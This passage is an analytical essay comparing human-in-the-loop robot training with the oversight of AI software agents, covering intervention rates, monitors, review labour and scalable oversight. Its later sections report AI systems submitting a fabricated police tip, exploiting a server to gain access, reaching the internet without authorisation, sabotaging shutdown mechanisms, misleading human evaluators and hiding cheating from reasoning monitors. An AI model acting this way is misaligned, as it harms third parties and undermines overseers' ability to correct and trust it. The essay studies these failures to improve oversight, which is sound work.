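If a person has to review every interruption, rare catastrophes again take a lot of labour to prevent. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor interrupts 12% of harmless runs. The reviewer then sees about 120 false alarms for each harmful run, and the monitor still misses around one harmful run in five. Testing the monitor also takes labour, even when labels are easy to get. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of harmful runs requires testing it on about 300 of them without a miss, and someone has to make sure that those runs were really harmful and resemble what the agent will do in use.

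## How much human time recent robot training uses

Since 2024, several teams have trained real robot arms on new tasks within an hour or two and published the training times. These times allow a rough estimate of how much human attention one task takes.

### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which many later systems build on or use as a comparison. In HIL-SERL, a robot arm practises a task by reinforcement learning while an operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a small 3D joystick, when the arm gets stuck or into trouble. The arm earns a reward only when a classifier classifies the camera images as showing a completed task.

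To prepare, the operator spends about five minutes collecting the classifier's training images and records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Each demonstration lasts about ten seconds, so recording them takes another five minutes or less, not counting resets.

The program keeps one store of demonstrations and another of everything the arm does during practice. Steps taken during a takeover go into both. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store, so human actions carry extra weight. If the first store holds 5,000 steps and the second 50,000, the program draws a takeover step 11 times as often as one the arm took alone. HG-DAgger copies the human actions, but HIL-SERL uses them to learn which actions lead to the reward, so the arm can become better at the task than its operator.

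Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for 11 of the 12 separately trained tasks, and six hours for threading a timing belt over two pulleys. The average was about two hours. Each trained policy then succeeded in all 100 unassisted attempts, so its failure rate under the test conditions is below about 3% with 95% confidence. HG-DAgger, with as many attempts and roughly as many takeovers, succeeded in 29% of attempts to insert a computer memory module and 2% of attempts with the timing belt.

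On some tasks, takeovers helped far more than extra demonstrations. A robot trained by the same method with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers inserted the memory module in 48% of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard. It did learn to flip an object in a pan without takeovers. For whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a movement too fast for anyone to correct, the team used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers.

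### The same method in other laboratories

Other teams have had very different results with HIL-SERL. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks, including inserting a plug and routing a cable with two branches, and it succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts. HG-DAgger did better on all five. The team's own method reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, not counting pretraining, and its final policies succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts. The method uses successful human runs to keep the learner from undervaluing the person's actions, and lets the learner search for better actions only close to ones that people have taken.

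Mo, Li and colleagues' *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a human takeover as evidence that the person preferred their own action to the one the robot proposed. Training moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the robot's proposed action, and this effect weakens once the robot's current action looks as good as the human's. OHP-RL pressed a bell in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL.

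This makes OHP-RL less dependent on precise corrections. When the operator only moved the robot out of danger instead of back on course, OHP-RL's success rate with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while the rate for a method that partly imitates the corrections fell from 66% to 30%.

Differences in tasks, training time and operators may all help explain this spread, and researchers probably tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. The two-hour average from the original HIL-SERL experiments is therefore a poor predictor for a new task in a new laboratory.

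### Corrections for larger models

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, use takeovers to improve policies that have already learned from demonstrations. Their two-armed robot hangs shirts, seals containers and packs takeaway boxes. The operator follows two rules:

1. First move the robot back to a familiar position, then complete the current part of the task.
2. End the attempt as soon as the takeover is over.

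The first rule teaches the robot to retry. Getting back to a familiar position is usually easier than hanging the shirt, because many positions will work. If each try has a 50% chance of success and the robot can always get back, it has a 94% chance of succeeding within four tries.

Ordinary recordings contain few recoveries. Hu and colleagues studied DROID, a large public dataset, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. They report that an earlier system reached about 75% success at hanging a T-shirt with more than 5,000 demonstrations. RaC outperformed the previous best method with a tenth of the data collection time.

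Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a method called RECAP to train its model π*0.6 on corrections and the robot's own experience. As *ROVE* describes it, a program estimates whether each short sequence of actions brought the robot closer to success than usual. The model trains on the actions and their ratings, and learns to favour the better actions. *ROVE*'s version of RECAP rates every correction as good once the operator has settled in. The paper's own method rates corrections individually and had a higher average success rate than that version on a humanoid robot.

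Over three rounds of practice and human takeovers, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. Each takeover required a motion-capture operator and a supervisor, who paused the robot until the operator was ready. The team then cut the pause from the recordings, so the training data don't show how long the switch took.

### Programs that steer the robot back

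Many human takeovers in HIL-SERL simply bring a stuck or wandering arm back on course. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automate these corrections with AutoSERL, which compares the arm's position with a recorded demonstration as the arm practises. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstration, AutoSERL moves it to the nearest point on that stretch, unless that point lies behind the arm. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, AutoSERL moves it back to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. The automatic corrections stop once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten of them.

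AutoSERL succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts on each of six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes to do the same and used 20 demonstrations per task, while AutoSERL used one. Without the replay mechanism, the program's automatic help sometimes guided the arm into positions where it got stuck, and the arm learned less well than with no help. On a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined when the help never stopped.

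Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a program that decides for itself when practice has become unproductive. It relies on a value V, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how far the task has progressed. The model behind this estimate learns from recorded runs. In successful runs the target rises evenly from 0 to 1, and in failed runs it stays at 0. The program then calculates

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − gainᵢ), summed over i = 0 to 7,

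where gainᵢ is the change in value i steps ago. It converts R to a score between 0 and 1 and intervenes if the score is at least 0.5, which means that R is at least 0.

If V has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, every gain is 0. The weights 0.9ⁱ add up to about 5.7, so R = 0.7 × 5.7 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02 and the program intervenes. If V instead rose by 0.02 in each of seven steps and then fell by 0.05 to 0.3, R is about −0.01 and the robot carries on. A single setback does not trigger an intervention if the robot had been making good progress. In practice, a network estimates R from the camera image and recent values, so stall detection can be wrong.

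Once triggered, the program searches a memory of 120 to 240 examples for the situation most like the present one. Each example pairs a situation with a more promising one that followed it in the same run. A separate policy then produces eight actions to move towards the better situation in the matching example, and the learner trains on the result. A person can still take over if this fails.

Across five tasks, humans controlled 14.6% of steps with UniIntervene, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a 57% reduction. Deng and colleagues also report 8.6% higher success, a relative increase from 81% to 88% over 100 test attempts per method. A difference of that size could be chance.

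UniIntervene's program for judging when the robot needs help does not change while the robot learns, so its judgments can become outdated. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a scheduler learns during training to choose between the robot's policy, a program that steers towards a demonstration, and a hand-built sequence of movements for the task. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a small penalty for using either the steering program or the hand-built sequence. At intervals, the robot must use only its own policy. These periods get longer if the robot makes enough progress and stays near the demonstrated path several times in a row.

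People controlled the robot for only 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL in the same tests, but people and programs together intervened in 56% of steps. Lin and colleagues removed the hand-built sequence on two tasks, and the robot learned neither. Choosing between the three controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, gave 75% and 80% success, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler, so most of the benefit came from having the helpers available.

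### Human time per task

The times in the table cover training on the robot and exclude demonstrations and other preparation. For the two rows marked with an asterisk, Lin and colleagues retested an earlier system with about as much practice as they gave their own.

| System and task | Training time | Steps under human control | Final success | Was watching counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, USB connector | 2.5 hours | Falls towards 0% | 100% | Only as part of training time |
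| HIL-SERL, timing belt | 6 hours | Falls towards 0% | 100% | Only as part of training time |
| ReF-HIL, plug | 41 min to reach 90% success | Falls to 0% | 92% | Only as part of training time |
| ReF-HIL, cable with two branches | 62 min to reach 90% success | Falls to 0% | 95% | Only as part of training time |
| HIL-SERL*, USB connector | 29 min | 52% | 90% | No |
| UniIntervene*, USB connector | 29 min | 10% | 90% | No |
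| UniIntervene++, USB connector | 29 min | 1% | 97% | No, though a person stands by |
| UniIntervene++, ring transfer | 131 min | 0.3% | 88% | No, though a person stands by |
| AutoSERL, USB connector | 8 min | None | 100% | No, though a person labels results |
| AutoSERL, drawer | 45 min | None | 100% | No, though a person labels results |

In the 29-minute USB runs, the operator steered for about 15 minutes with HIL-SERL and about 17 seconds with UniIntervene++. If someone has to watch the robot throughout, each run still takes 29 minutes of their attention. In UniIntervene++, a person serves as a safety override, but the system does not signal when they are needed, so they must notice danger themselves. Takeovers occurred mainly early in training, so the person might be able to leave later, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. Anyone who stays has to watch for problems that become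 increasingly rare, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

### Where the saved work goes

People spend some of the saved time on preparation. UniIntervene needs recorded successes and failures before training starts, and its memory contains recoveries from earlier runs. Its 14.6% figure excludes the human work in those recordings. For UniIntervene++, someone has to build a sequence of movements for each task and a way to locate the objects. AutoSERL needs only one demonstration, but a person has to choose two recovery points on it.

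Reported robot training times can also exclude human work done for pretraining. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, 15 to 76 minutes of robot data raised success from roughly 14–23% to 64%. Those minutes don't include the demonstrations used to clone the robot's starting policy, to which it learned only small adjustments. With a large pretrained model, this work can be spread over many tasks, whereas demonstrations for a single task have to be justified by their benefit to that task alone.

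People also do other work during training. In AutoSERL, they label whether each attempt succeeded, which HIL-SERL's classifier does automatically after its five minutes of data collection. ReF-HIL's operators also mark states from which the robot cannot recover. Unless a script can reset the scene, somebody has to put the plug back on the table after every attempt. RaC probably requires more resets, because its second rule ends an attempt after a single takeover, even if most of the task remains.

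Automatic help can also fail on a new task. AutoSERL trained without human takeovers in its own study, but people had to control the robot for 14% of steps in Lin and colleagues' tests. In one attempt, the gripper closed without grasping a ring. AutoSERL brought the arm back to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring.

### What a falling intervention rate means

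HIL-SERL's intervention rate fell to zero partly because Luo and colleagues instruct operators to intervene often at first and gradually less as the robot improves. The final 100 unassisted attempts are much better evidence than this decline that the robot had learned the task.

The operator's habits can also change the rate considerably. In two papers from the same laboratory, HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard with the same model of arm and reached 85% final success. People controlled the arm for 30.5% of steps in *UniIntervene* and 63.1% in *UniIntervene++*. Differences in setup may account for part of the gap, but a rate that can double without a change in final success is a poor measure of competence. In methods such as ThriftyDAgger and AIM, the rate also depends on the threshold for requesting help.

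The intervention rate would also fall if the supervisor got tired or grew more tolerant. *ReF-HIL* shows that a low rate can be misleading, whatever its cause. In the cable task, the team compared the method with a variant that kept imitating the human actions. Interventions declined at a similar pace early on. After about 70 minutes, people controlled the variant for 11% of steps, but it succeeded alone in 45% of attempts, while ReF-HIL succeeded in 90% with no interventions. Success rates recorded during training can hide such a gap if they include attempts that a person rescued.

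A robot may also need less help because it practises in a narrow range of situations. AutoSERL's main tests did not vary the starting positions. HIL-SERL's tests varied them, but only within a limited area, and Luo and colleagues did not test it in unstructured surroundings. Its robots coped when someone moved the target or forced a gripper open, though the team demonstrated this without measuring success rates.

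Measuring the robot's success rate without help at regular points during training, from both familiar and new starting positions, would separate these explanations. If interventions fall while unassisted success rises, the robot is learning. If interventions fall but unassisted success stays flat, the supervisor has probably become more tolerant or less attentive. If unassisted success rises only from familiar positions, the robot has learned a narrow version of the task. Where failures could do damage, the supervisor can stop an attempt and count it as a failure.

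Lin and colleagues measured part of this on the ring task. The policy's unassisted success rose from 0% to 88%, while its share of control, compared with the two helper programs, rose from 36% to 91%. The robot needed less help because it had become more capable, at least in the situations they tested.

Such tests take little time on short tasks. Running 20 ten-second attempts every 15 minutes would add 20 minutes to a 90-minute run, plus time for resets. Testing new positions too would double that. Twenty attempts cannot reliably distinguish 80% success from 90%, but they would usually reveal when a robot that needs little help in training still fails half the time alone.

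## What the robot results predict for more capable agents

Several robot arms trained with human takeovers needed no help after an hour or two of practice. If software agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites) followed the same path, one person could oversee many of them with a small budget of interventions that shrinks as they improve. That expectation rests on five premises:

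1. The need for help falls as the learner improves.
2. The learner, or a program that monitors it, can tell when it needs help.
3. The supervisor, once called, knows the right action.
4. The task can wait for the supervisor, or someone can undo the error.
5. Training does not teach the learner to avoid calling.

Robot researchers often had three advantages. Anyone can see whether a ring is on its peg, and a cloth stays on the table until the supervisor is ready. In most robot-gated methods, a fixed rule decides when to ask for help, so the learner gains nothing by staying silent. People supervising a faster agent on harder work may have none of these advantages.

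### Whether better agents need less help

In *UniIntervene++*, the robot relied less on help as it got better at the ring task, but the task never changed. People give a more capable software agent harder work, so its need for help can stay the same while it improves.

The most detailed data on this come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic examines the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This resembles the robot results, but the successes include sessions in which a person stepped in, so they do not show how well the agent would have done alone.

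Across all users, the trend depends on the measure. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. They can also interrupt a turn, which is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all approvals switched off | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

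Suppose a turn contains 20 actions. A user who approves each one makes 20 decisions per turn, while a user who has switched approvals off and interrupts 9% of turns makes about one decision every 11 turns. The number of human decisions falls by a factor of more than 200, although the interruption rate almost doubles. Anthropic infers from the interruptions that experienced users still monitor the agent actively, which is plausible, but nobody recorded how much of the time they were watching.

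Agents also need more help on harder tasks. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users who give a more capable agent harder tasks may therefore get as many questions as before.

Someone who expects budgets to shrink can reply that the relevant measure is the amount of help per unit of work, which can fall enormously. In September 2026, dozens of agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under one researcher's direction. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) says the agents worked "largely autonomously". *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, two months later, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, or 28,700 agent-hours, without a researcher steering them.

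The second team did have help from earlier work. Researchers gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the September proof. A program reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time was left. Most importantly, a computer could check every step of the proof, so no person had to judge whether the mathematics was right. The result shows that agents can complete a task of this kind without human steering, but since nobody directed them, it doesn't measure how many agents one person can direct. The September figure of one researcher to dozens of agents is closer to measuring that, but it comes from a single project and doesn't include how often the researcher stepped in.

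### Whether anyone can tell when help is needed

ThriftyDAgger's robot could call a supervisor at any time and still failed some of its training attempts. Besides calling for help, a language model can explain what it is unsure about. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops for user input more often than its users interrupt it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and requested approval before acting in 11%.

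In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The second group fits what Teegavarapu and colleagues found with robots, where takeovers followed a stall in progress. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The data include the number of questions it asked, but no estimate of how often it should have asked and did not.

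One such case became public in October 2026. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police form with an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content. If so, its uncertainty was probably low, and a rule that calls for help when the model is uncertain would not have done so, just as an ensemble does not call for help in a familiar but dangerous state.

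A separate monitor can catch cases the agent is not unsure about, and monitors should improve along with the models they are built from. But the monitors Gu and colleagues tested failed to intervene in time in about one in five harmful runs. A monitor that examines agents one at a time may also miss harm that arises from their interactions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound into unwanted results across many.

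Asking the user to approve every action avoids the need for a detector, but the user then has to spot the unwanted actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic therefore introduced a mode in which a program decides which actions can run without the user's approval. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the unwanted actions in the figures under discussion.

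Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for such prompts at 93%. That rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. If one proposed action in 100 were harmful, a careful user could reject all the harmful ones, along with some they merely dislike, and still approve 93%. A user who approved 93% at random would stop only 7% of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, someone would have to insert known bad actions among the prompts and count how many each user approves.

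### Whether the supervisor knows the right answer

In the Q-OIL study, people's corrections were often no better than what the robot was about to do, even though they could see what it was supposed to achieve. With a more capable agent, the supervisor may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one.

The October disclosures include cases at both ends of this range. Anyone who saw the false police tip would have recognised it as wrong. In another case Bot Mutiny describes, the model Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's server. The model found a script there that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. A supervisor approving each step would have needed to know how such attacks work, since each step might have looked like ordinary troubleshooting.

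Researchers have tested whether weaker judges can evaluate stronger systems, usually by withholding something from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of a stronger model that could read the stories argued for opposite answers. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. When weaker models judged, the figures were 76% and 48%.

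Debate seems to help most when the judge lacks information. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found that debate beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, the results were mixed. This second situation is harder for oversight, because a quotation can settle a question about a story for a judge who hasn't read it, but a step in an advanced argument may not convince a judge who can't follow the rest.

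AI has also helped people find errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring errors in a chatbot's code, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with the model caught about as many errors as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones than it did. They apparently contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms, which is useful but a smaller role than knowing the right answer.

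Training a model on human approval can make it harder to supervise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. After this training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The robot experiments contain nothing comparable, because a robot that fails to grasp a ring cannot persuade its supervisor that it succeeded.

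In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds as the overseen side becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models play four oversight games and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of oversight was 52% in debate, but only 9% to 14% in the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in code. These are simplified games between models, so the ranking of the games is more informative than the percentages.

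One good reason for more optimism is that a learner can surpass its supervisor, as RLIF's simulated walker did. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found something similar when they trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could draw on what it already knew and ignore some of the mistakes in the labels. This works less well if the supervisor makes systematic mistakes that are easy to copy, or if the stronger model doesn't already understand the task better than the supervisor does.

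The second reason is that checking is often easier than doing. People could trust the 13 million lines of the September proof without being able to write them, because a program verified them. People still had to check that the formal statement matched Fermat's Last Theorem, but that statement is short. Much other work has no such checker. A business plan or a security review can meet every written requirement and still be bad, and the supervisor has to notice.

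### Whether the error can wait

A cloth-folding robot can wait for its supervisor, but a driverless car that stops for help may block the road. If an agent works faster than a person, it can also do more before its supervisor responds to a mistake. At ten actions a second, it would complete about 27 in the 2.72 seconds that an average driver needs just to touch the controls.

Most of what software agents do today is easy to undo. From a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic estimates that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that a small budget for human intervention could be enough. If a group of agents takes 10,000 actions an hour and a program holds back the 80 irreversible ones, a person who needs 30 seconds for each can review them all in 40 minutes. But a model classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering,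 where people routinely keep old versions of their work. The irreversible share could be much higher in sales or medicine.

Being able to undo an error also helps only if someone notices it. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the police tip on 18 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's own account gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. A spam filter had therefore limited the damage, rather than anyone supervising the agent.

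Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including the tip and getting around limits on access to data. The company considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far minimal. The delay in detection is more worrying than the harm, because a worse action of the same kind might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

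A more serious incident took longer to find. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did found three incidents but missed this one, because it left out a set of transcripts that staff came across in August.

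Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first program flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work, to review the flagged transcripts, and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. Human review on that scale is impractical, so the miss rate of the programs matters a great deal. The search found all four known incidents, but by the rule for rare failures, this shows with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 53% of incidents like them.

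Blocking an action before it takes effect removes the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked under similar controls, with no internet access and a classifier that checked every command and file edit before it ran. Like Saunders and colleagues' Atari blocker, such a classifier can miss a new kind of error. After the October incidents, Anthropic built tools that blocked every case it had described, but it already knew about those cases when it tested the tools. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works reliably. Isolation makes waiting safe, but it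 also prevents the agent from doing any task that needs the outside world.

### Whether training teaches the agent to avoid help

RLIF trains a robot to avoid takeovers. That is harmless if the only way to prevent a takeover is to do the task well. A more capable agent may have other ways, such as hiding its mistakes, avoiding the places where people look, or disabling the mechanism that stops it.

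Orseau and Armstrong (2016) analysed the basic problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it in. Suppose sorting earns 0.6 per trip and fetching earns 1, or nothing if the person interrupts. Fetching then averages 0.5 because of the interruptions, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though nobody wanted to discourage fetching.

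Whether this happens depends on how the learner estimates value. Two standard methods of reinforcement learning update the value of an action towards these targets:

Sarsa: reward + γ·Q(next state, action taken there)

Q-learning: reward + γ·max Q(next state, any action).

If the supervisor forces the robot to stop in the next state, Sarsa uses the low value of stopping to update its estimate for the earlier decision to go outside. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available, as if no one had interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up with the policy that would be best without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa have this property, but standard Sarsa does not. The supervisor must leave some attempts uninterrupted so that the learner can find out where its actions lead. Q-OIL's separate value estimates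 solve a related problem.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A simulated agent had to walk through a spot where a switch stopped it half the time, but could take a detour to press a button that disabled the switch. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from what happens under its current behaviour, learned to press the button, while a method based on Q-learning did not. Companies commonly train language models with methods closer to A2C, so Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee does not cover them.

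The guarantee also covers only a bias in learning from past interruptions, not an agent that has read about off-switches, works out that one might prevent it from finishing a task, and plans around it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave language models simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown was coming. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, even when told not to interfere, and in one setting the rate reached 97%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour in the models they examined. The resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

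This is a fair reply to the idea that the models were trying to preserve themselves, but it is less reassuring about supervision, since real instructions are often incomplete. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it disclosed in October "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent with that habit could treat a supervisor's block as another restriction to work around. Neither the shutdown experiments nor the October cases show that earlier interruptions caused the habit, and rewards for finishing tasks might be enough to explain it.

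A penalty for asking can also suppress calls without any resistance at all. Suppose each call costs the learner c, a detected failure costs F, and help always prevents failure. If the chance of failure is p and the trainers detect a share d of failures, reward favours calling only if

p·d·F > c.

With F = 1, c = 0.01 and every failure detected, the learner should call when its chance of failure exceeds 1%. If the trainers detect only one failure in ten, the threshold rises to 10%. A failure that people discover 72 days later may come too late to affect training, so slow detection lowers the number of calls even if the agent has not improved. *UniIntervene++* also penalised the use of help, but its task reward showed whether each attempt had succeeded, so failures were easy to detect.

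The simplest precaution is to have a monitor, rather than the learner, decide when to call a human, as most robot-gated methods do. This works as long as training does not reward the learner for passing the monitor. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for reasoning the monitor flagged, it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. A developer who wants to keep a monitor useful may therefore have to give up using it to improve the agent directly.

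### If everything changes tenfold

We can estimate how these changes affect a supervisor's workload from the time to judge one case, the switching latency, the failure rate and the number of agents per person. The starting values below are invented for illustration.

Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, and one action in 100 needs a person. A perfect monitor would call the person for only those ten actions each hour. Each call takes 30 seconds for the round trip and 90 seconds for the judgement, so the calls take 20 minutes of every hour.

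The monitor also needs checking. If a person looks for failures by reviewing randomly chosen actions in one sitting, the labour formula gives 90 × 100 = 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours, for each failure found.

| What changes tenfold | Minutes of calls per hour | Hours of review per failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2.5 |
| A judgement takes 15 minutes | 155 | 25 |
| A round trip takes 5 minutes | 65 | 2.5 |
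| One action in 1,000 needs help | 2 | 25 |
| One person has 100 agents | 200 | 2.5 |
| All four | 200 | 250 |

With all four changes, the agents fail a tenth as often, but answering their calls takes more than three people working without a pause. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can oversee, stays at 31, because an agent that at first worked for an hour and then needed two minutes of help later works for ten hours and needs 20 minutes. One person can therefore oversee ten agents comfortably, but not 100.

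To bring the calls back to 20 minutes an hour, failures would have to become 100 times rarer instead of ten times. Reviewers would then need 2,500 hours to find one. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures takes about 300 failures, which would require 750 hours of review at the start and 750,000 at the end. So an agent can improve until it needs very few calls, while checking that those calls are the right ones by sampling its ordinary work becomes practically impossible. Deliberately searching for failures, as Uesato and colleagues did, would reduce these hours, but only for failures that the search can find.

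A fixed budget increases the workload. If the monitor always refers 1% of actions, the 100 agents generate 100 calls an hour, only ten of which are necessary. At 20 minutes each, all 100 calls would occupy 33 people.

The four quantities are unlikely to change by the same factor, and some may be connected. An agent that works alone for ten hours leaves more for the supervisor to catch up on, so each call may well take longer as calls become rarer.

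### Predictions that experiments could refute

Researchers could settle most of these questions by planting known errors in an agent's work and measuring what supervisors do. The table separates measured results from extrapolations to more capable agents.

| Quantity | Measured so far | Extrapolation | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds per label in games and robot simulations | Minutes or hours for long software tasks, unless a program can check the result | Reviewers catch the same share of planted errors in day-long tasks as in ten-minute ones, and take no longer |
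| Switching latency | 2.72 seconds on average for a driver's first input, and 20 seconds or more to judge other cars' speeds | Grows with the amount of work the agent has done alone | The time to a first correct decision is the same after five minutes of unattended work and after five hours |
| Rarity of failures | People missed 7% of tools when half of all images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did | Users approve a larger share of bad actions as these become rarer | The share they approve stays level as planted errors go from one in ten to one in 1,000 |
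| Agents per person | About 43 cars per remote agent on duty at Waymo, and dozens of agents per researcher in one mathematical project | Many more where a program checks the work, and far fewer where a person has to judge it | One person can supervise equally many agents on both kinds of work without missing more planted errors |

The prediction about rarity has the best support because it comes from controlled experiments with people, although people miss less when they can correct a hasty answer. The prediction about switching latency is the least certain. A robot cannot explain how the ring got wedged, but a software agent can summarize five hours' work in a few seconds. If the summary is accurate, supervisors could switch faster even as agents work alone for longer. But they would be relying on the agent's own account, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding agents for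 approval can make such accounts more convincing without making them more accurate. An experiment should therefore measure both the time supervisors save by reading a summary and the errors they miss afterward.

Finding out whether agents learn to avoid calling requires a different test. Researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, penalising only one of them for each call, and then give both copies tasks that they are known to fail without help. If the penalised copy calls less often on those tasks too, it has learned to avoid calls it needed. The inequality above predicts that the gap between the copies will widen as the trainers detect fewer failures.
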